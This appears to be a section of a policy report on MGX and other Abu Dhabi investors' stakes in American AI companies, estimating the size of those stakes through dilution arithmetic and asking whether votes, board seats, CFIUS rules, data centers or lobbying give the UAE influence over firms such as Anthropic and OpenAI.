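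MGX has not published its total investment in OpenAI, its percentage or the type of shares it holds, and neither company has announced an MGX seat on OpenAI's board. Given OpenAI's valuations, MGX's stake is almost certainly below the 10% threshold for foreign direct investment. Each $1 billion bought about 0.64% of OpenAI in October 2024 and 0.33% at the later valuation of $300 billion, at which even $10 billion would have bought 3.3%.

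### xAI, now part of SpaceX

Data Center Observer's *MGX* lists two investments in xAI. MGX took part in a $6 billion round in December 2024, before the pledge, and a $20 billion round in January 2026. Both sums are totals for all investors.

Soon afterwards, xAI became part of SpaceX, as Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reported on 5 February. Fortune (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into the same $20 billion round and that its xAI shares became SpaceX shares. MGX's xAI shares presumably did too, since its first fund now lists SpaceX among its holdings. In a merger like this, shareholders of the smaller company usually end up with a lower percentage of a much larger company.

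SpaceX then listed on the stock market in June 2026 at a value of about $1.77 trillion, so $1 billion would buy less than 0.06% of the company. MGX's directors reviewed an investment in SpaceX "following its public offering", according to Varghese. It is unclear whether MGX bought more shares in the offering or the directors only discussed the shares MGX already had.

Two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022, when it was a rocket and satellite business. The merger made them part-owners of a large AI developer too. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both International Holding Company and MGX, two of the Emirati investors in SpaceX.

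SpaceX also leases computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic signed an agreement to use chips in SpaceX's two Colossus data centers, according to an Anthropic announcement reproduced by GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund. MGX owns shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic.

### Anthropic

More is known about MGX's stake in Anthropic because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February 2026 funding round, which raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. MGX then joined a $65 billion round in May at a $965 billion valuation and bought more shares in the public offering.

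MGX's own contributions are mostly undisclosed. Two days before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited unnamed people who said MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". That is the best public figure for any one of its investments in the three developers, although the talks weren't final. The round totals can be a misleading guide to how much MGX invested, since hundreds of millions would be at most about 3% of the $30 billion.

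Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists MGX among the buyers of Series G-1 shares in February at $259.14 each. Startups normally sell investors preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold for a low price. These shares normally convert into ordinary shares when the company goes public.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares have one vote each, while Class N shares have the same economic rights but generally no vote. "Strategic business partners" hold most of the Class N shares. MGX bought Class A shares in the offering, the only kind Anthropic offered to the public. MGX's older shares are probably Class A too, since it is a financial investor rather than a business partner like Amazon or Google. No MGX representative has joined Anthropic's board.

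An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's whole stake in Anthropic had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion. The gain alone is 1.1% of that, and the stake is worth the gain plus what MGX paid, so MGX must own more than 1.1%. If it paid $5 billion in total, it owns about 1.4%. It would own 2% only if it had paid $15 billion.

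*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi as Anthropic's "part-owner". That is accurate, but other investors own far more. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after its IPO, and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). MGX is one of the largest institutional investors, a group that excludes the founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026).

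### How a stake shrinks as its value grows

Suppose that MGX's "hundreds of millions" in February 2026 came to $500 million. To find the percentage it bought, divide the money by the company's valuation, including the new money:

$500 million ÷ $380 billion = 0.132%

When Anthropic sells new shares, MGX's existing shares become a smaller percentage of the company. In May, new investors paid $65 billion for shares in a company worth $965 billion, so they got 6.7% of it. Each existing shareholder's percentage shrank to 93.3% of what it had been, and MGX's went from 0.132% to 0.123%.

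The same thing happened in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and sold another $26 billion of shares privately. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the new shares from both sales made up roughly 7.2% of it.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | New money | MGX's example stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | 0.132% | $500 million |
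| May 2026 | $965 billion | $65 billion | 0.123% | $1.18 billion |
| November 2026, offer price | About $1.5 trillion | About $107 billion | 0.114% | $1.7 billion |
| November 2026, first close | About $1.75 trillion | None | 0.114% | $2 billion |

The stake shrank by about an eighth as a percentage of the company, but its value quadrupled. The calculation slightly understates dilution because it leaves out shares that Anthropic gave to employees. It also slightly overstates dilution because it treats the whole public offering as new shares. In the preliminary filing, existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the shares on offer, and those sales don't dilute anyone.

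An investor can prevent dilution by buying its proportional share of each new round. In May, that would have cost MGX about $86 million, or 0.132% of the $65 billion round. MGX invested in that round and again in November, so its real percentage may have held steady or risen.

### The shares from FTX

The $20 billion gain is too large to have come mainly from the 2026 rounds, so most of it probably came from shares that MGX got earlier and much more cheaply. Anthropic's valuation rose 4.6-fold between February and the first day of trading. If MGX had invested a full $1 billion in February, it would have gained at most $3.6 billion. To make the other $16.4 billion on shares from the May round, it would have needed to buy more than $20 billion of them, close to a third of that round. The shares it bought in the public offering had risen only 17%.

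The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned roughly 8% of Anthropic when it collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a price of $884 million, but that covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares. Filings in the bankruptcy case list the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment Company, a Mubadala company that agreed to pay about $500 million. UAE Perspectives confirms that Mubadala invested in Anthropic in 2024 and describes MGX's later purchase as building on that investment.

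Two-thirds of an 8% stake is 5.3% of Anthropic. If that cost $884 million, the sale valued the company at about $16.6 billion, and Mubadala's $500 million bought about 3%.

Hussain Sajwani, a private Emirati investor who chairs the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. He now values them at about $3 billion, 60 times what he paid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If he paid the same price as Mubadala, his stake began at 0.3% of Anthropic and has fallen to about 0.17% because the company has since sold new shares.

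At that rate, Mubadala's shares would be worth about $30 billion if it had kept them all. That is more than enough to explain MGX's gain, if Mubadala passed some of the shares to MGX, which it helped found. Newsio (2025), citing the data provider PitchBook, offers a little support for this: it listed Anthropic among MGX's investments in October 2025, four months before the round that MGX co-led. But nobody has announced a transfer, and MGX could have bought its early stake from someone else.

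The Abu Dhabi state's total stake in Anthropic depends on who now holds the FTX shares. If MGX holds them, or Mubadala has sold them, the total could be little more than 1%. If Mubadala still has all of them and MGX's stake is separate, the two together own about 3%. Anthropic's management knows which is correct, as do a few people in Abu Dhabi, several of whom have roles at both MGX and Mubadala.

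### TikTok and other American holdings

MGX's clearest stake is in TikTok's US joint venture, although TikTok is better known for videos than for AI. TikTok had belonged entirely to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American officials feared that China could use it to collect data or influence what Americans watch. To address these fears, the joint venture took over data protection, content moderation and the security of TikTok's recommendation algorithm in the United States.

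MGX, Oracle and Silver Lake each took 15% of TikTok's US joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to EnterpriseAM. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were due to hold the rest. The parties set the closing for 22 January 2026, according to Startup Scene's *Abu Dhabi-based MGX Acquires 15% Stake in TikTok US Joint Venture*. MGX's share is worth roughly $2.1 billion, based on a valuation of about $14 billion for the business, but MGX hasn't published what it paid.

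This is also the only case where MGX is known to have a director. The National (2025) cited a Bloomberg report in September 2025 that the three main investors would receive board seats. When the venture launched, it named David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, as one of seven directors. Most of the directors are American, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok*.

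MGX's 15% stake in TikTok is above the 10% threshold for foreign direct investment, so it should count if MGX's voting share matches its economic share. MGX's stake in Anthropic, worth more than $20 billion, doesn't count.

MGX has also invested in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data. It first bought a stake in December 2024, co-led a $1 billion round in 2025, and joined a $5 billion round at a $190 billion valuation in 2026. Each $1 billion invested in the 2026 round bought about 0.5% of the company.

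Altera makes FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The 2025 deal valued the company at $8.7 billion, so the 51% stake that MGX and Silver Lake bought was worth at most about $4.4 billion. The Media Office calls MGX a "strategic investor" in the purchase but doesn't say how the two firms divided the stake.

MGX's first fund also holds an undisclosed stake in the North American business of Vantage Data Centers. This may explain the UAE's connection to the Texas campus on the embassy's list of deals. Once that campus is running, the stake could earn the UAE some credit for matching its own data centers.

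Some of MGX's other well-known investments are outside the United States, so they can't count toward the pledge however it is interpreted. They include Khazna, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Isomorphic Labs, a British drug discovery company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### What came before the pledge

The table lists the known Emirati stakes in American AI companies and their suppliers, except Stargate and Aligned. The amounts for funding rounds are totals from all investors.

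| Company | Emirati investor | Before 21 March 2025 | Since then | Emirati share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 | Round at a $300 billion valuation, 2025; $122 billion round, 2026; secondary purchases, dates unclear | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX | Unclear | $30 billion and $65 billion rounds and public offering, 2026 | A little over 1% (estimate) |
| Anthropic | Mubadala | About $500 million of FTX's shares, 2024 | None known | About 3% when bought; now unknown |
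| Anthropic | Hussain Sajwani | $50 million of FTX's shares, 2024 | None known | About 0.17% (estimate) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | MGX | xAI's $6 billion round, December 2024 | xAI's $20 billion round, January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| SpaceX, including xAI | International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi | SpaceX shares, 2022 | None known | Undisclosed |
| TikTok US joint venture | MGX | None | January 2026 | 15% |
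| Databricks | MGX | A round in December 2024 | $1 billion round, 2025; $5 billion round, 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Altera | MGX, with Silver Lake | None | 2025 | Part of 51% |
| Vantage Data Centers, North America | MGX | Date undisclosed | Date undisclosed | Undisclosed |

By the end of 2024, Emirati investors already owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their later purchases are still new investments, and probably much larger ones, because the funding rounds grew so quickly. But MGX was set up to invest in companies like these a year before the White House announced the pledge. Anthropic's value also rose more than fourfold in nine months, so MGX had good reason to buy more even without the pledge.

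## Did the stakes give the UAE influence over US AI companies?

The shares themselves probably gave the UAE little influence. MGX has roughly 1% of the votes at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. MGX and OpenAI have kept the terms of their deals private, so outsiders can't rule out that MGX has special rights at OpenAI. The chipmaker Cerebras is the clearest case of an American AI company depending on Emirati money, and it depended more on G42's orders than on G42's investment.

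An investor has influence if it can get a company to do something the company would not otherwise do. It might use its votes or a board seat, act on information others don't have, or withhold money the company will need later. A state investor can also offer or refuse business in its own country, and may benefit if the company lobbies Washington on its behalf.

Investor influence is hard to observe. Investment contracts are usually private, as are reviews by CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments. A company that has given in to an investor has no reason to announce it. The lack of reports of MGX pressuring OpenAI is therefore very weak evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic's share structure is much better evidence against influence, because it limits what MGX could do even if it tried.

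### Votes and board seats

Before it went public in November 2026, Anthropic planned to issue one special share to a company owned by its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Shareholders elect the other directors, but the founders can win those elections on their own if they vote together.

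MGX's share of the vote at Anthropic is small under any plausible assumption. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company. If all their shares are non-voting and MGX owns 1.4% of the company, MGX has about 2% of the ordinary voting shares. Those shares carry 49.9% of the votes, so MGX has just under 1% of the total vote. If Mubadala still has the Anthropic shares it bought from FTX's estate, Abu Dhabi's combined share of the vote could be about 2%.

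Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust will take over once enough of them have left. Neither outcome gives MGX a bigger role. The special share is new, though, so the founders may have had less formal control in February and May 2026, when MGX joined Anthropic's funding rounds. Even then, an investor with a little over 1% would have needed many allies to win a vote.

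Much less is public about OpenAI. MGX has no announced board seat there, but it could have other rights, such as regular briefings or a veto over certain decisions. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is so large that MGX would find it hard to influence shareholder votes. A $10 billion stake would have been less than 0.6% of the company when it listed in June 2026.

MGX does have a formal say in TikTok's US joint venture, where MGX's chief strategy and safety officer is one of seven directors. A director can read board papers, question managers and argue for a policy, but a single director's vote can decide an outcome only if the other six disagree.

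### Access to information

Investors in private companies usually get financial reports, which help them decide whether to invest again but wouldn't help anyone copy an AI model. Details of how a developer trains or protects its models would be far more valuable to a foreign state. There is no public evidence that MGX gets these details from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it must publish its accounts, and securities rules discourage it from giving one shareholder important news before the others.

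The UAE may learn more about OpenAI by being its landlord. Even if American companies operate all the computers on the Abu Dhabi campus, G42's managers will know how much power and space those companies use and when they expand. That information could be commercially useful, but it would not give the UAE the models.

### When a small stake needs a security review

CFIUS, a committee of several US agencies led by the Treasury Department, can ask for changes to a deal it has concerns about, and the president can block a deal. The committee originally reviewed investments that could give a foreigner control of an American business. After Congress widened its powers in 2018, the Treasury extended reviews to some stakes that don't give control, as the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) sets out.

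The extension applies to businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A developer with many millions of chatbot users would probably qualify for its data alone. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, CFIUS can review a small stake in such a business if the investor gets any one of these:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
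- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director
- a part in the company's substantive decisions, "other than through voting of shares"

The size of the stake doesn't matter for this test. A fund that owns 0.5% of a company and has an observer on its board can be reviewed, while a fund that owns 5% and has none of these rights generally can't. State investors can therefore generally avoid a review by buying shares without these rights.

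Investors can also stay passive by going through someone else's fund. In an example in the eCFR, a foreign investor sits on a fund's advisory board, which offers expertise but doesn't control what the fund buys. The investor gets no technical information, board rights or say in decisions at the company the fund invests in, so CFIUS rules don't cover its indirect stake. This could suit ADIA when it invests in an American private equity fund. It is less useful to MGX, which manages its own fund. Some investors must file with CFIUS before closing a deal, and one of the eCFR's exemptions from this requirement for funds applies only if the fund's manager isn't foreign.

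No CFIUS review of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX has become public. CFIUS may have reviewed some of them confidentially, or MGX may have given up the rights that would have triggered a review.

MGX's TikTok stake is different because it came with a board seat at a business that holds personal data on a large share of Americans. The sale needed US government approval anyway, under the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell. In their report, Senate Banking Democrats note MGX's 15% stake and Trump's statement that TikTok's new owners would be "Great American Patriots and Investors".

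### G42 and Cerebras

The best-documented review of an Emirati investor in AI concerns G42's stake in Cerebras, a California company that competes with Nvidia. G42 agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025, according to NBC Miami, and the two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They then changed the agreement so that G42 would get non-voting shares. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reports that the companies argued these shares should not need a review and asked in September 2024 to withdraw the filing.

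CFIUS was still considering that request six months later, and Cerebras had to keep postponing its stock market listing. Giving up voting rights can remove the formal need for a review, but officials may not drop it quickly. They had reason to look beyond the shares, because a very large customer can do more harm by cancelling an order than most shareholders can by voting. G42 had provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

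On 31 March 2025, ten days after the White House announced the $1.4 trillion pledge, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. Senate Banking Democrats list the clearance among ten Trump administration decisions that benefited the UAE, and they raise the possibility of "pay to play". The timing is suggestive, but a more ordinary explanation is that the companies had been trying to end the review since the previous autumn, and by then G42 had given up its votes. It is unclear whether CFIUS attached any conditions.

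Cerebras publicly thanked the leaders of G42 and the UAE. According to the Senate report, the company has since begun recruiting engineers in the UAE and plans to put a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi. This may be normal business, since suppliers often open offices near their biggest customer. It is still the closest thing in the public record to an American AI company changing its plans because of Emirati money, though that money was mostly payment for computers.

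### The fast track for known investors

The UAE had reportedly long lobbied for faster CFIUS reviews before Trump promised a fast track in February 2025. In May 2025, the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program and began piloting it with a sample of investors who file often. These investors answer a long questionnaire about themselves before they bring CFIUS a particular deal, so that officials have less to find out later. CFIUS states that neither the program nor the pilot changes which deals it can review or the legal process for reviewing them.

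The program has not started yet. The Treasury asked for public comments by 18 March 2026, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. A Treasury official expected the program to start in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

Emirati funds should do well on one of the proposed criteria, a long record of filings, but the others may be harder to meet. According to the law firm Pillsbury, most of the questions concern an investor's closeness to "Adversary Countries", a group that includes China. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and is vice chairman of MGX, is also the UAE president's special envoy to China. Pillsbury also stresses that joining the program does not guarantee approval of any deal. CFIUS has not named the investors in the pilot, so it isn't public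 whether any are Emirati.

A faster review would not by itself give the UAE more influence over a company, but it could change what Emirati investors ask for. Investors can now avoid months of uncertainty by forgoing board seats and access to technical information. If reviews become quick and predictable, asking for a board seat will bring much less delay and uncertainty.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

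In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. This was a change from the year before, when Anthropic declined Saudi investment on national security grounds and Amodei wrote an essay arguing that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

Amodei's main reason was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without some of it, according to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. He also thought the rivals had left Anthropic little choice. The developers had failed to agree on a common position, and he described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. He admitted that the investment would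 "enrich dictators" and wrote that he was not thrilled about it. But he also said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

He proposed limits on the investments, which should be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" so that investors would not gain leverage. CFIUS makes a similar distinction, since an investor with purely financial rights would normally have no board seat and no technical information. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has kept to these limits with MGX.

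Despite these limits, Amodei also saw a risk that an investor's "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give it "some soft power" and make its other requests harder to refuse. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to "some of these other things", which probably meant closer involvement in the region, such as data centers there. An investor can use this kind of power without any rights if the company believes that the next investment depends on keeping the investor happy.

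Events since then have partly matched the worry, since MGX invested in Anthropic three times in 2026. But this kind of soft power depends on how badly a company needs the next investment and whether anyone else would provide it, and Anthropic's position is now much stronger on both counts.

At the time of the memo, a large Gulf investor could have made a real difference to Anthropic. Before its two 2026 rounds, which supplied $95 billion, the company had raised only about $46 billion. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. That was more than twice the $49 billion in MGX's entire first fund, and Anthropic's operations were bringing in more cash than they used. The stock market listing then brought in roughly another $100 billion and gave the company access to almost any investor in the world.

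Anthropic will need more money, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. But MGX provides a small part of the money going to AI companies. They raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to data provider Dealroom's figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). If MGX had spent its whole fund in those six months, it would have provided 12% of the total.

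### OpenAI's closer partnership

OpenAI formed much closer ties with the UAE than Anthropic did. It took MGX's money earlier, made MGX a founding partner in its American Stargate venture and put its name on Stargate UAE. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the technology leaders who accompanied Trump to the Gulf in May 2025. Anthropic had nobody on the trip, according to Kurko.

| Possible source of influence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
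|---|---|---|
| MGX's votes | About 1%, against 50.1% for the founders | Undisclosed |
| MGX board seat | None | None announced |
| Technical information for MGX | None known | None known |
| Repeat funding from MGX | Two rounds and the public offering in 2026 | Six investments since October 2024 |
| Data centers in the UAE | None known | Stargate UAE, planned at 1 gigawatt |

An entry of "none known" in the table does not mean there are none. The 50.1% figure for Anthropic's founders comes from a legal filing, and Anthropic would face serious consequences if it were false. Most of the information on OpenAI comes from what the two companies have chosen to announce.

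OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi could give the UAE more influence than MGX's shares do. If OpenAI comes to rely on a gigawatt of computing there, the UAE could slow its expansion through permits, electricity or rent, and OpenAI would have a reason to avoid disputes with the government. The dependence would be limited, because one gigawatt is about 5% of the roughly 20 gigawatts OpenAI has planned. The UAE also depends on OpenAI, because G42 is building the site for it and would struggle to fill the space if OpenAI left and Washington objected to the replacement.

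The Stargate site in Abu Dhabi also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want the United States to defend the UAE, whether or not anyone in Abu Dhabi asks it to argue for that. Iran has threatened the site, which TNW values at $30 billion.

Anthropic may have been tactful about the UAE in public. Biddle sees a double standard in a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The company discussed China's use of AI for censorship and repression at length, but didn't mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a dictatorship, owned part of it. Amodei had called Gulf rulers dictators in private, so the omission can't be explained by ignorance.

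It is still weak evidence of influence, because the paper was about the race with China, and the UAE isn't competing to build the strongest models. A company might also avoid insulting a shareholder out of politeness, without any pressure. Stronger evidence would be a position that Anthropic held before MGX invested and dropped afterwards. The known reversal, on whether to take Gulf money at all, came before MGX's large investments, and Amodei attributed it to competition for capital.

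### Lobbying in Washington

American companies wanted the UAE to get chips, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang pressed for it more visibly than anyone. But they had their own reasons. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, Microsoft had customers in the country, and OpenAI wanted computing power. MGX isn't known to hold shares in Nvidia or Microsoft, so companies evidently could support the UAE's access to chips without having an Emirati shareholder. No public evidence shows that MGX asked OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI to lobby for chips, but such a request could easily stay private. It might also be unnecessary if the company already wanted the UAE to get them.

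During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, some of its investors contacted the Trump administration on the company's behalf, according to a Reuters report cited by The Information. The report did not name MGX among them. Anthropic's investors disagreed about the dispute. Fortune (2026) found some who were pleased that the company had stood firm, including one who called it a "net positive" for the company. The investors do not seem to have forced Anthropic to back down, although they had much more money at stake than most of its customers.

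The UAE can also reach the White House more directly than through an AI company. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. Afterwards G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board, according to the Senate report, and another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

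MGX then used World Liberty's new digital currency, meant to stay at one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer can earn interest on the dollars backing the currency. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would produce $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. One party's staff wrote the Senate report, and nobody has shown that any of this money bought a policy. But with a 49% stake, board seats and an income for the president's family, the UAE would have little need for OpenAI as a go-between.

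### Why Anthropic isn't on the July 2026 list

A July 2026 BIS rule let eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The list includes OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, although MGX has invested in all three. The difference could look like a reward for OpenAI's closer partnership, or a punishment for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's criticism of Gulf governments.

Emirati ownership is a poor predictor of which companies BIS listed. The other six are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, none of them known MGX investments. BIS left out Anthropic, which MGX has invested in, and Databricks, which MGX has backed three times.

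Lutnick had also already named six of the companies on the list as possible data center operators in the UAE in May 2025, fourteen months earlier. BIS added only Apple and Meta. Most of these companies run large data centers themselves, and several already had plans for the UAE. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies and had no known site in the UAE, so it had little reason to import chips.

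MGX's investments can't explain why Lutnick named four companies besides OpenAI and xAI. MGX had invested in those two by May 2025 and did not co-lead an Anthropic round until 2026, but Abu Dhabi also had a stake in Anthropic by that date, through Mubadala's purchase from FTX's estate.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government may also explain its absence from the UAE list, though not its absence in 2025. Fortune reported that by early March 2026, the Pentagon had announced a deal with OpenAI instead of Anthropic, and the State and Treasury Departments had said they would stop using Anthropic's products. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State before adding a company to the list, so Anthropic might well have met resistance if it had applied in the summer of 2026, but there is no public sign that it did.

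BIS has not published a reason for leaving Anthropic out. If Anthropic announced a UAE site and asked to join the list, and BIS refused while approving similar companies, the political explanation would become much stronger.

The list may matter more in the future. Eight of the largest American technology companies can now bring chips into the UAE without asking permission each time. They would lose that ability if BIS downgraded the country, so they all have a reason to defend the UAE's status in Washington. Six of them have no known investment from MGX, and their reason comes from access to the country's land and electricity.

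### American influence over G42

The best evidence of influence shows Americans changing how an Emirati company behaves. According to TNW, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with a board seat and audit rights, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud.

If an Emirati fund had bought the rights in an American AI company that Microsoft bought in G42, the board seat alone would have let CFIUS review the deal, and the audits would probably have given the fund nonpublic technical information. Microsoft also supplies the cloud that G42 relies on. MGX is not known to have any comparable right at OpenAI or Anthropic, even though its Anthropic stake is worth many times what Microsoft paid for its share of G42.

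The US government was part of that deal. CP24 reports that G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States to get the investment cleared. The known agreement, however, is G42's contract with Microsoft. Either way, G42 changed its suppliers and accepted outside checks because Americans wanted it to.

American demands have since grown from monitoring of G42's computing clusters to pressure for American ownership before G42's license exemption expires in April 2027. No Emirati official is known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to become Emirati-owned, and such a request seems implausible, which suggests that the United States has more bargaining power.

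American AI companies can replace the UAE's money more easily than the UAE can replace American chips. A developer that loses MGX can look for money from other sovereign funds, technology companies or, if it has gone public, the stock market, but G42 can't buy large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's anywhere else. Cerebras was the exception, because for a time it had only one large customer.

G42 accepted conditions each time in exchange for chips and American partners. It could have refused, but only by settling for a much smaller business built with Chinese equipment. It may have complied less fully than it seemed. G42 had promised to give up its Chinese investments, but in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over its China fund. The Senate report treats this as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China. The transfer took the investments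 off G42's books, as the Americans had asked, but left them in Abu Dhabi.
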